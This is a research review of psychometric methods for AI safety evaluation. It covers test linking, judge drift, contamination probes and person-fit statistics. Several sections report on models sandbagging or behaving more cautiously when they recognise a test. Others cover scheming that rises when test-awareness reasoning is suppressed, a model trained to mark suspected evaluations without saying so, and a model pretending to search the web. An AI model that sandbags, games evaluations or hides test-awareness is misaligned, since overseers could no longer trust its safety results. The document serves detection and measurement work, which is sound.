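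Replacement items can instead be too hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Each model had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. An item that every model fails is no more informative than one that every model passes, although a very hard item may become useful as models improve.

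### Linking one version of a test to the next

When maintainers revise or replace a test, later scores are on a new scale. To connect them to the earlier scores, an evaluator needs results from models tested on both versions.

Costa tried this with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their scores and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

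If the slope were 1, the evaluator could join the two series by multiplying every old horizon by the same number. With a slope of 1.206, two systems that were 16-fold apart on the old version would be about 28-fold apart on the new one, so a constant multiplier would make progress seem to speed up at the switch. The evidence that the slope exceeds 1 is not strong, because the lower end of the interval is close to 1. The method also treats the old scores as exact, and random error in them tends to make the estimated slope too shallow.

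Costa recommends planning for revisions with an anchor panel, a group of systems or items chosen to cover the old range of scores and several model families. The choice of systems can matter as much as their number, because the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to both the spread of their old scores and the square root of their number. Seven systems with twice the original spread would give about as precise a slope as 28 with the original spread, if the noise stayed the same.

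According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), perfectly stable anchor items are neither realistic nor necessary for a valid comparison. The paper also points out that the link between test versions has its own error, because the statistician estimates it from the same data as the item parameters. A trend across versions should therefore have a wider margin of error than a trend within a single version.

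Scores can also jump when the software that runs the test changes, even if the items stay the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark organisation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the model's provider, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. If a record switched setups without noting it, the benchmark would appear to saturate suddenly. A similar change in METR's time-horizon programme could affect much of the evidence on AI progress at once, since 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came from that programme.

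### When the grader changes

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the regrading of stored answers as a continuous check on language model judges that monitor products. The evaluator sets aside a fixed set of responses that people have already scored, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals, between its normal tasks. The responses and human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

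The statistical test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each regraded response by:

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g₀ is the average gap when monitoring began, g is the gap on the latest response (both rescaled to between 0 and 1), and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. This version is a bet that the gap has fallen, and a second one with the opposite sign is a bet that it has risen. If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that a given stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

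A standard significance test lacks this protection when someone repeats it after every new result, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's experiments, a repeated z-test at the 5% level raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li then made two real changes to the judge. When a newer Gemini model replaced an older one, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. Stricter instructions also lower the product's scores, so the product's alarm can go off first. Under Li's rule, the change is still attributed to the judge if the judge's alarm follows within a set window. This works only if the judge regrades the fixed responses often enough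 to set off its alarm in time.

The change of Gemini model shifted scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the 67 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' work fell between 0.957 and 0.999, and a similar shift in a safety judge could be as large as that entire 0.042 range. Li tested helpfulness ratings and summaries, though, not safety prompts. A change that affects only new kinds of answer, such as a partial refusal that older models never gave, may not show up in fixed responses.

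Human graders also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes in the study were on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

Across all these votes, 17.1% were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar when Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared when they compared each voter with their own earlier votes. (Voters wrote their own prompts, so some undetected change in the prompts remains possible.)

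Eighteen models had enough votes for separate analysis, and 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly trend from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that trend from its results. The average apparent decline fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three of the 18 models still showed a significant decline, since the correction removes only what the models have in common. A safety evaluator could make the same correction with stored responses from old models, which would be a stricter reference because both the prompts and the answers would stay fixed.

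Voters' relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is encouraging for probe items, because comparing old and new prompts in one session is also a relative judgement. A grader that becomes stricter should lower both pass rates, and much of the effect should cancel when the evaluator compares them in logits.

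### Item-level change between model versions

Pass rates on many items change from one model version to the next even without a leak, which makes it hard to identify leaked items by checking which ones a new model passes more often than its predecessor did. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

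These small gains were the net result of larger movements in both directions:

| Model pair | Items reliably improved | Items reliably worse | Items always passed or always failed by each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 67.4% |

(The paper also contains a higher count for the Llama pair, 591 changed items instead of 426. The table uses the lower one.)

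Cacioli borrows a definition of reliable change from clinical psychology, in which the change in an item's pass rate, divided by the standard error of the difference, must be above 1.96 or below −1.96. The standard error is the same for every item, and it is small because most items hardly vary, so a change of two passes in ten is enough to count. But a model with a steady 50% chance of passing an item would differ by two or more passes between two sets of ten attempts about half the time. Some of the smaller changes are therefore probably noise, but noise cannot account for the larger ones, since the median change among the Qwen items that moved was nine passes in ten.

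At these rates, between 22 and 31 of the 200 old prompts in the running example would become easier from one version to the next. If 20 prompts had leaked, the evaluator would have to find them among others that had become easier for different reasons. (MMLU-Pro is public, so leaks may also have caused some of the improvements Cacioli reported.) Looking for items that became easier in several model families wouldn't help much, because the changes in the Llama and Qwen pairs had a correlation of only 0.11, and a leak into one developer's training data would also affect only that developer's models.

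Testing each item only once makes it harder to find the items that changed. For the Llama pair, single answers missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, and flagged 329 items, 83 of which had not. Cacioli estimates that three answers per item would be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

Changes in performance also varied by topic. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, whereas Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at physics, economics and psychology. An ordinary model update could therefore create a score gap between old items and probe items if they cover different topics.

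Total scores on safety-related benchmarks also change a lot between model generations. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks, which covered truthfulness, bias, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. Sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.2 points under the study's assumptions. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

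The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. Two of these used labels derived by simple rules. Fan and colleagues did not keep the answers to individual items, so nobody can check which items produced the changes. Still, the results suggest that an eight-point rise on a public test is ordinary and weak evidence of a leak. A gap between old prompts and probe items is more specific evidence of a leak, because a general change in the model should affect both sets.

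### Harder probe items and older models

Probe items could help with saturation as well as leaks if some of them are hard enough. Suppose the 200 old prompts all have a = 1 and b = 0, and the newest model is at θ = 4. The old prompts give total information of about 3.5, which means a standard error of 0.53. Twenty new prompts with a = 1 and b = 4 would give 5, more than all 200 old ones. If the evaluator calibrated the new prompts and scored them alongside the old ones, the standard error would fall to about 0.34.

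The difficult part is calibrating the new prompts to the same scale as the old ones. The newest model passes nearly all the old prompts, so it provides a poor link between the two sets. A much older model at θ = 0 passes the new prompts only 2% of the time, so its answers provide little information about how hard they are. A model at θ = 2 is more useful because it passes about 88% of the old prompts and 12% of the new ones, which gives moderate information about both.

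An evaluator who waits until every current model has reached θ = 4 will have to go back to models from the intermediate period, which may no longer be available. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied models sold through a large online marketplace and found that developers typically announce a version's retirement after 11 months and stop serving it after 16. Old models are also worth keeping as reference points. Because a widely used index of model capability is rescaled whenever its benchmarks change, the economists built their own with an item response model and fixed its zero at the ability of GPT-4o as released in May 2024.

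Evaluators can prepare for this by trying hard probe items early, while models that fail some of the old prompts are still in service. They can also keep a panel of open-weight models, as Costa suggests, because they can store the weights and run the models on each new batch of prompts. They would need to preserve the test software and settings too. An open-weight model whose training ended before anyone wrote the prompts can also serve as the clean comparison described earlier.

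## Experiments on evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Comparing old prompts with new probe items cannot reveal that a model is more cautious whenever it recognises a test, but other evidence may. If the model is more cautious on only some prompts, its pattern of answers may look odd. If it is more cautious on all of them, its answers should differ from those it gives to the same requests outside a test.

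### Improbable patterns of answers

Exam boards look for cheating and careless work with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a candidate's answers are, given the candidate's estimated ability. Someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a low value even if the total score is ordinary. One of the most popular of these statistics is l_z. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a formula equivalent to this:

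l_z = Σ(X − P)w / √(Σw²P(1 − P)), where w = ln(P/(1 − P))

Both sums run over the items. X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, P is the predicted probability of a pass given the test-taker's ability, and w is that probability in logits. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 10 easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of 10 hard ones. If it passes 9 easy items and 1 hard one, it scores 10 out of 20 and l_z is 0. If it passes 7 easy items and 3 hard ones, its score is the same, but l_z is about −3.0.

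If the ability were known exactly, l_z on a long test would follow a standard bell curve, and about 10% of honest test-takers would fall below −1.28. In practice the statistician estimates ability from the same answers, which brings the predictions closer to the answers and makes l_z vary less. Sinharay derives a simple correction, which replaces the sum under the square root with:

Σw²P(1 − P) − (ΣP′w)²/I

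P′ is the slope of P with respect to ability, and I is the total Fisher information. If a = 1 for every item and a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in one half of the set and a 50% chance in the other, the uncorrected l_z has a standard deviation of about 0.86 instead of 1. The lowest tenth of honest models then score below about −1.10.

If a were 1 and all the items were equally difficult, the corrected sum would be zero, because no pattern of answers would be more unusual than any other with the same total. A saturated safety test comes close to this case. Person-fit therefore works best when a test includes some items that the model is likely to fail. Harder probe items could serve this purpose, but only after calibration, because an uncalibrated item has no predicted P.

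### Audits of artificially cautious models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried l_z on 196 HarmBench items. They simulated sandbagging with the maximum-caution prompt described earlier, in plain, persona and incentive versions. They applied the caution to every item (uniform), only to items in the model's weakest harm category (targeted), or only to items with a trigger phrase (triggered).

The auditor did not know which runs were sandbagged and had no honest run of the suspect model for comparison. A run counted as suspicious if l_z was −0.87 or lower. The team chose this cutoff because a tenth of 171 ordinary models fell below it, which fixes the false-positive rate at 10%. The audits flagged these runs:

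| Scope of the caution | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

A model that suddenly refuses everything in its weakest category passes items that are normally hard for it while still failing easier ones elsewhere, which lowers l_z. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere (a uniform run) looks much like an ordinary model with a higher θ. In the plain and persona versions, l_z flagged uniform runs only about twice as often as honest models. These rates are rough because each combination had only 10 or 11 runs, but a shorter test of 100 items gave similar results for the plain version.

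A 10% false-positive rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose an evaluator audits 100 models, of which 5 sandbag selectively. The audit would flag nearly all 5, along with about 9 or 10 of the 95 honest ones, so roughly two flags in three would be false. A model can also have a low l_z because it has memorised some of the hard items or because its developer trained it heavily on a single topic.

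To catch uniform caution, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability (θ) on a 40-item test with its past ability. They flagged a run if the difference was larger than the smallest gap a test of this length can resolve. Uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to raise the pass rate on an item with a = 1 from 50% to 84%. Targeted and triggered caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs, including all the plain and persona runs that l_z had missed. Together, the comparison and l_z caught 94% to 97% of runs in every scope. However, an honest model can fail either check, so the combined audit's false-positive rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

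Comparing a model's ability with its past ability requires a baseline that was not distorted by the model recognising the test. In the experiment, the baseline was the same model without the added instruction. An evaluator testing a new model has no such record, and if the model recognised the test the first time, its baseline would already be inflated. A previous version of the model is a poor substitute, because θ can also rise when a developer makes a model safer.

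The evaluator has to check that the provider has not changed a model while keeping its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by comparing new answers with stored ones, item by item. They collected 500 new answers from each of 16 hosted models and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models among them. One hosted model's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, while repeated sampling would explain a difference on about 2%. An evaluator comparing abilities could mistake a change like that for sandbagging.

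The audits show that item statistics can detect changes in caution, but they do not show whether real models make such changes. The researchers told the models that they were in a test and how to behave. They did not test models trained to behave differently under evaluation, and they acknowledge that such models might be harder to detect.

On multiple-choice capability tests, sandbagging can also affect which answer positions a model chooses. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose the positions almost equally often when answering honestly (an evenness of 0.977, where 1 is perfectly even), but strongly favoured some positions when instructed to do badly. An evaluator can check for this without calibrating any items, but not on a test of refusals, which has no answer positions.

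### Does recognising a test change the answers?

Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but recognising the test may not be the cause. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies on this. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stated awareness often correlates with safer behaviour across models, and claim in their title that verbalised awareness inflates measured safety. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

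A model's suspicion that it is being tested could correlate with refusal because the prompts that raise suspicion are also the ones it would refuse anyway. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) compared responses from three reasoning models after a judge had classed each response as aware or unaware of a test. The models carried out the action in question in 15% to 30% of aware responses and 39% to 46% of unaware ones. But for all three models, hypothetical scenarios were more common among the aware responses, which could explain part of the difference.

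*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in an experiment with Qwen 3 32B. The researchers removed a sentence about being in a safety test from the model's reasoning and let the model continue. It refused 76.3% of the time when it mentioned testing again and 67.2% when it did not. They do not interpret this difference as causal, because the two groups of responses probably differed in other ways.

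Some interventions have larger effects. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly acts against its instructions. Suppressing the model's reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. The effect may depend on the behaviour. A model deciding whether to conceal an action has an obvious reason to consider who is watching, but it may refuse a request for a dangerous recipe whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

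A model may still be aware that it is being tested after its statements of that awareness are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) studied coding models that had been trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned being tested. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found from editing a model's statements therefore do not rule out a large effect from recognizing the test.

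According to Donnelly and colleagues, Deckenbach, Puerto and others (2026) found that models trained on information about how evaluations are designed may score as safer even when they never mention being tested. As with the questionnaires discussed earlier, this knowledge should help models on new probe items as much as on old ones.

### A model that marks what it takes for a test

If evaluators could tell when a model recognises a test without saying so, they could compare its behaviour on the prompts it recognises as tests with its behaviour on the rest. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study, to see whether this is possible.

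They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in most of its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for recognition on each prompt. The model, told in its system prompt that it belonged to this family, used the sign in these percentages of its answers:

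| Prompts | Nothing said about testing | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Telling the model had a large effect, which suggests that the sign tracks its belief about being tested and not just the format of the prompt. When it wasn't told, the model relied mostly on exam-like cues. It marked harmful requests less often than ordinary conversations from WildChat, though that dataset contains many toxic messages and attempts to test the model. The sign also missed some of the model's suspicion. Before this training, Qwen had said in 14% of its HarmBench responses that someone might be evaluating its intentions or behaviour, but across the benchmarks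 the sign was slightly less common on prompts that had drawn such remarks.

The team then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using methods fitted to the original Qwen. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked response above an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best of ten linear classifiers had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The best of 22 readings from a second method reached 0.72, and the best result from a third was 0.63. These figures are biased upward because they are the best of many attempts. All three methods were close to guessing on one of the four sets.

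Different measures of evaluation awareness agree too weakly to substitute for one another. Heidari and colleagues compared their internal classifier's scores with what six models said about being tested, and found correlations below 0.19 for every model and layer. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared six measures across up to 37 open models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. The models best at telling tests from ordinary conversations changed their responses to harmful requests least when the framing changed. A high score for recognizing tests therefore does not show how inflated a model's safety results are.

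### How test-like are the probe items?

Keeping probe items secret does not make them look less like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Two of the evaluations were private to OpenAI. The classifier relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a particular file. A new probe item written to match the old ones will usually share those cues.

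The contamination check requires scored and probe items to match in style, which hides evaluation awareness because a model that recognizes a test can behave the same way on both sets. An evaluator could instead write probe items that look like ordinary conversations. But if the scored items still look like a test, a model that is more cautious in tests will pass more of them than of the probe items. Pass rates of 90% on the scored items and 75% on the probe items would then look like evidence that the scored items had leaked, even if the model had never seen either set.

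Format and context are also easy to confuse. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested a linear classifier trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages by reading Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity. The classifier labeled 94.5% of the user messages as tests after they were rewritten as benchmark questions, but it labeled none of the informally worded test prompts as tests.

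A second classifier, trained on both formats in both contexts, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and correctly labelled all the informal test prompts. These results are limited because the informal test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset's style. Neither classifier labelled any AdvBench or HarmBench prompt as a test. Together with the low rate of section signs in Donnelly's experiment, this suggests that a plain harmful request may look less like a test than an exam question or a staged scenario does.

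### The same task in two contexts

To separate awareness from contamination, an evaluator can present the same task in a test-like form and in a form that resembles ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference in results the evaluation differential:

ED = P(T) − P(D)

P(T) is the average score for a behaviour in test-like contexts, and P(D) is the average for the same tasks in deployment-like contexts. In one example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and developers consider up to 10% acceptable in deployment. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25%, well over the limit.

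An average over test-like and deployment-like cases cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test-like case and no deployment-like case, while another behaves safely in half of each. Both score 50% on an equal mixture. The evaluator therefore has to report results for the two kinds of case separately, which is easy if the deployment-like cases are unscored probe items.

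This is a form of DIF analysis, with contexts in place of groups of test-takers. The usual first step is to match on ability, but if the evaluator estimated θ separately in each context and matched on it, the comparison would not show a uniform rise in caution. Because the same model takes both forms, the evaluator can instead treat its ability as fixed and examine the whole difference between its results on the two forms.

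Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tasks in test-like form and 76 in deployment-like form. It passes 15 tasks only in the test-like form and 1 only in the other. The remaining 84 tasks have the same result in both forms and say nothing about the direction of the difference. McNemar's test, which Nayan and colleagues used, compares the two kinds of mismatch. In its simplest form:

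z = (15 − 1)/√(15 + 1) = 3.5

Treating the forms as unrelated sets would give a z of about 2.7. With only 20 pairs in the same proportions, the paired z would fall to about 1.6, so a few probe items would not be enough.

An evaluator who also wants to check for contamination needs three sets of items: the old prompts, new prompts in the same test-like form, and those new prompts in a deployment-like form. The following invented pass rates show how the causes would differ, assuming that the old and new tasks are equally hard and that rewriting has no effect of its own:

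| Cause | Old prompts, test-like | New prompts, test-like | New prompts, deployment-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old prompts leaked | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| The model is more cautious in tests | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| The model is safer everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Rewriting an old prompt to compare contexts may also weaken the model's memory of it, a problem that using new prompts avoids. Evaluation awareness and contamination can still overlap, because a model that has read the old test may recognise its prompts and become cautious only on them, which would look like ordinary contamination.

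The assumption about rewriting is the hardest to satisfy. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same mathematics items in English and ten other languages. On average, 48.3% of the items tested showed significant differential item functioning (DIF), and the mean shift was 1.14 logits, enough to change a pass rate from 50% to 76%. Changing an item's context within one language should alter it less than translating it, but an evaluator cannot assume the change has no effect.

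*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured the effect of rewording a prompt separately from the effect of changing its setting. Llama-3.3-70B compared countries in five settings, such as a news article or a school assignment. In a stratified test, rewording had a significant effect in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the setting had one in 31 of 60. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 and 3, respectively. The study did not concern safety or tests, but an evaluator could use the same control by writing two versions of each test-like prompt and measuring how much the results differ when the context stays the same.

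Telling a model that a situation is real can change its behavior, so it does not create a neutral deployment condition. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models HarmBench requests under five framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, which suggests that awareness of a test makes models more cautious. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. Models therefore look safer under the graded framing than under the original prompts, but slightly less safe than under the "real" framing.

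The measured effect also depends on the scoring rule. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair framed as real and the other as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but clear compliance hardly changed because most of the difference was in ambiguous answers. A test that requires a refusal would show a fall in safety, while one that counts only clear compliance as a failure would not. In the HarmBench experiment, scoring by a language-model judge produced 21 significant differences among 140 comparisons, whereas a simple keyword check of the same kind of responses produced one.

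Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore require the same scoring in both contexts. They also propose testing whether people can tell the two forms apart without being told which is which, then removing suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues used EvalAwareBench, a 2026 benchmark that takes a similar approach. They describe it as separating how recognisable a test is from a model's tendency to act on that recognition. An evaluator needs to measure both, because a model may recognise a test and still answer as usual.

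Real conversations are another source of deployment-like items. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 judged these conversations to be tests about as often as it did real traffic, and all three of the study's measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

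Conversations from ordinary use show how a model normally behaves, but they rarely contain the extreme requests used in safety tests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. To test for such a failure, the evaluator would have to put a test task inside a realistic conversation, which might make the conversation look staged.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A model asked to do something unusually dangerous might suspect a test even in real use. If the same tasks occur in deployment, the model would be suspicious there too, so the test results could still be representative. When a task exists only as a test, there is no credible deployment version to compare it with, and Vishwarupe and colleagues classify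 the effect of the test as undetermined, however large the sample.

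## Tests of IRT assumptions on language models

Drift tests, ability comparisons and person-fit statistics compare a language model's answers with the predictions of an IRT model. If the IRT model's assumptions fail, an evaluator can get an alarm even when no item has leaked and the language model has behaved as usual. Psychometricians developed ways to check these assumptions on people, and researchers have recently begun to check them on language models.

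### One trait or several

The two-parameter model assumes unidimensionality, meaning that each language model has a single ability for the whole test. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this puts the models in the same order on every item. If model A is more likely than model B to pass one prompt, it must be more likely to pass all of them.

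Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether their eight safety benchmarks measure a common trait. They estimated the abilities of 134 models on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to find a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations between the eight sets of abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for unnecessary refusals, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more dangerous requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

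The evidence for more than one trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. When the team fitted IRT models with one to four traits to the individual answers, one standard criterion favoured two, while predictions for held-out language models improved clearly up to three. The traits' names are also provisional, because the three groups of benchmarks match three kinds of grader. All four refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, both contextual-harm benchmarks search for set phrases, and the truthfulness pair uses a classifier and a text-similarity score. Some of what looks like a trait may therefore come from how the grader scores answers, in which case a new grader could shift a whole group of items at once.

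Knowledge questions come much closer to measuring a single trait. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated two abilities for each of 1,000 models, one for MMLU's science and mathematics (STEM) questions and one for the rest, and the two correlated at 0.965. Two abilities still predicted held-out answers better than one, by far more than chance would explain, but they raised the probability assigned to each actual answer by only about 0.035% on average. In the safety study, a second trait raised it by about 2%, although the two studies tested this in different ways.

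The second MMLU trait matters substantially for a few models. On scales with a standard deviation of 1, the two abilities were within 0.25 of each other for 83.5% of models, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 higher on STEM. If an evaluator compared old STEM items with new non-STEM ones, a gap of 0.88 logits, such as between pass rates of 71% and 50%, could come from Qwen2-72B's relative strength in STEM alone.

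Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, examined correlations between items within each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using about 6,500 model entries from two leaderboards. In high school psychology, the largest component of these correlations explained 64% of the variance and was 12.7 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, it explained 26% and was only 1.7 times as large as the next. The mathematics questions separated models poorly, and 121 of the 270 in high school mathematics had an estimated discrimination of zero. Many models may therefore have been guessing, so the algebra result need not mean that algebra requires several skills.

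### False drift from a second trait

Suppose a safety test has 150 prompts that a model should refuse and 50 questions that it should answer truthfully. Every item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and last year's models are at θ = 0 on both traits, so they pass half of each set. In the new generation, θ is 1.5 higher for refusal and unchanged for truthfulness, and no item has leaked.

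The new models pass 82% of the refusal prompts and 50% of the truthfulness questions, or 74% overall. A one-trait model turns that 74% into a single ability of 1.04 and expects it to hold for every item:

| Items | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Expected from one trait | Apparent change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 refusal prompts | 50% | 82% | 74% | 0.46 easier |
| 50 truthfulness questions | 50% | 50% | 74% | 1.04 harder |

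Calibrating on more models makes this problem worse. With 20 models in each calibration, Lord's test would give each truthfulness question an absolute z of about 1.6, too small to flag. With 200 models, that value would rise to about 5.2, and the refusal prompts would reach a z of about 2.0 in the direction a leak would produce.

Probe items can lead to the same mistake. If all 20 new items were truthfulness questions, the new models would pass 74% of the scored items and 50% of the probes. Checking an older model would not reveal the mistake, because it would pass half of both sets and the gap would appear only in the new models, as it would after a leak. If 15 of the probes were refusal prompts and 5 were truthfulness questions, the same proportions as in the scored test, both pass rates would be 74%. Random assignment within each topic therefore protects the comparison without any assumption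 about how many traits there are.

Mixing harmful requests with harmless ones is even riskier. A more cautious generation of models passes more of the harmful-request items and fewer of the harmless ones, so the harmful-request items seem to get easier while the rest seem to get harder. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all their items, the average loading (the strength of an item's link to the trait) was +0.92 for HarmBench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. An IRT program that allows only positive discriminations cannot represent that pattern.

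### Items that change difficulty between groups

IRT also assumes invariance, meaning that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test-takers once the groups are on one scale. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance.

Translation gives a clean test because the same models answer the same questions in each language. Besides the mathematics items discussed earlier, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers 400 MMLU questions in English and six other languages, answered by 103 models. On average, 31.8% of the items tested showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 21% in the least affected language to 69% in Swahili. The mean shift was 1.50 logits. On the mathematics items, languages agreed less on discrimination (0.19) than on difficulty (0.53), on a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items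 identically.

These figures depend on the anchors, which were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Because the anchors were chosen from the same answers, a shift common to many items can affect them too and go undetected, as described earlier. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle Swahili better.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes the same data another way, giving the model a separate ability in each language and keeping each item's difficulty fixed. For any item, the difference in logits between a model's results in two languages then equals the difference between its two abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. This can explain why a model is weaker in Swahili on every item, but not why items shift by different amounts. The DIF analysis counted such items after removing the average effect of each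 language.

For drift monitoring, the more relevant groups are model families and generations. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* found differential item functioning (DIF) between families in 30% to 45% of items. At those rates, 60 to 90 items could appear to drift if an evaluator calibrated a 200-item test on Llama models and then tested another family.

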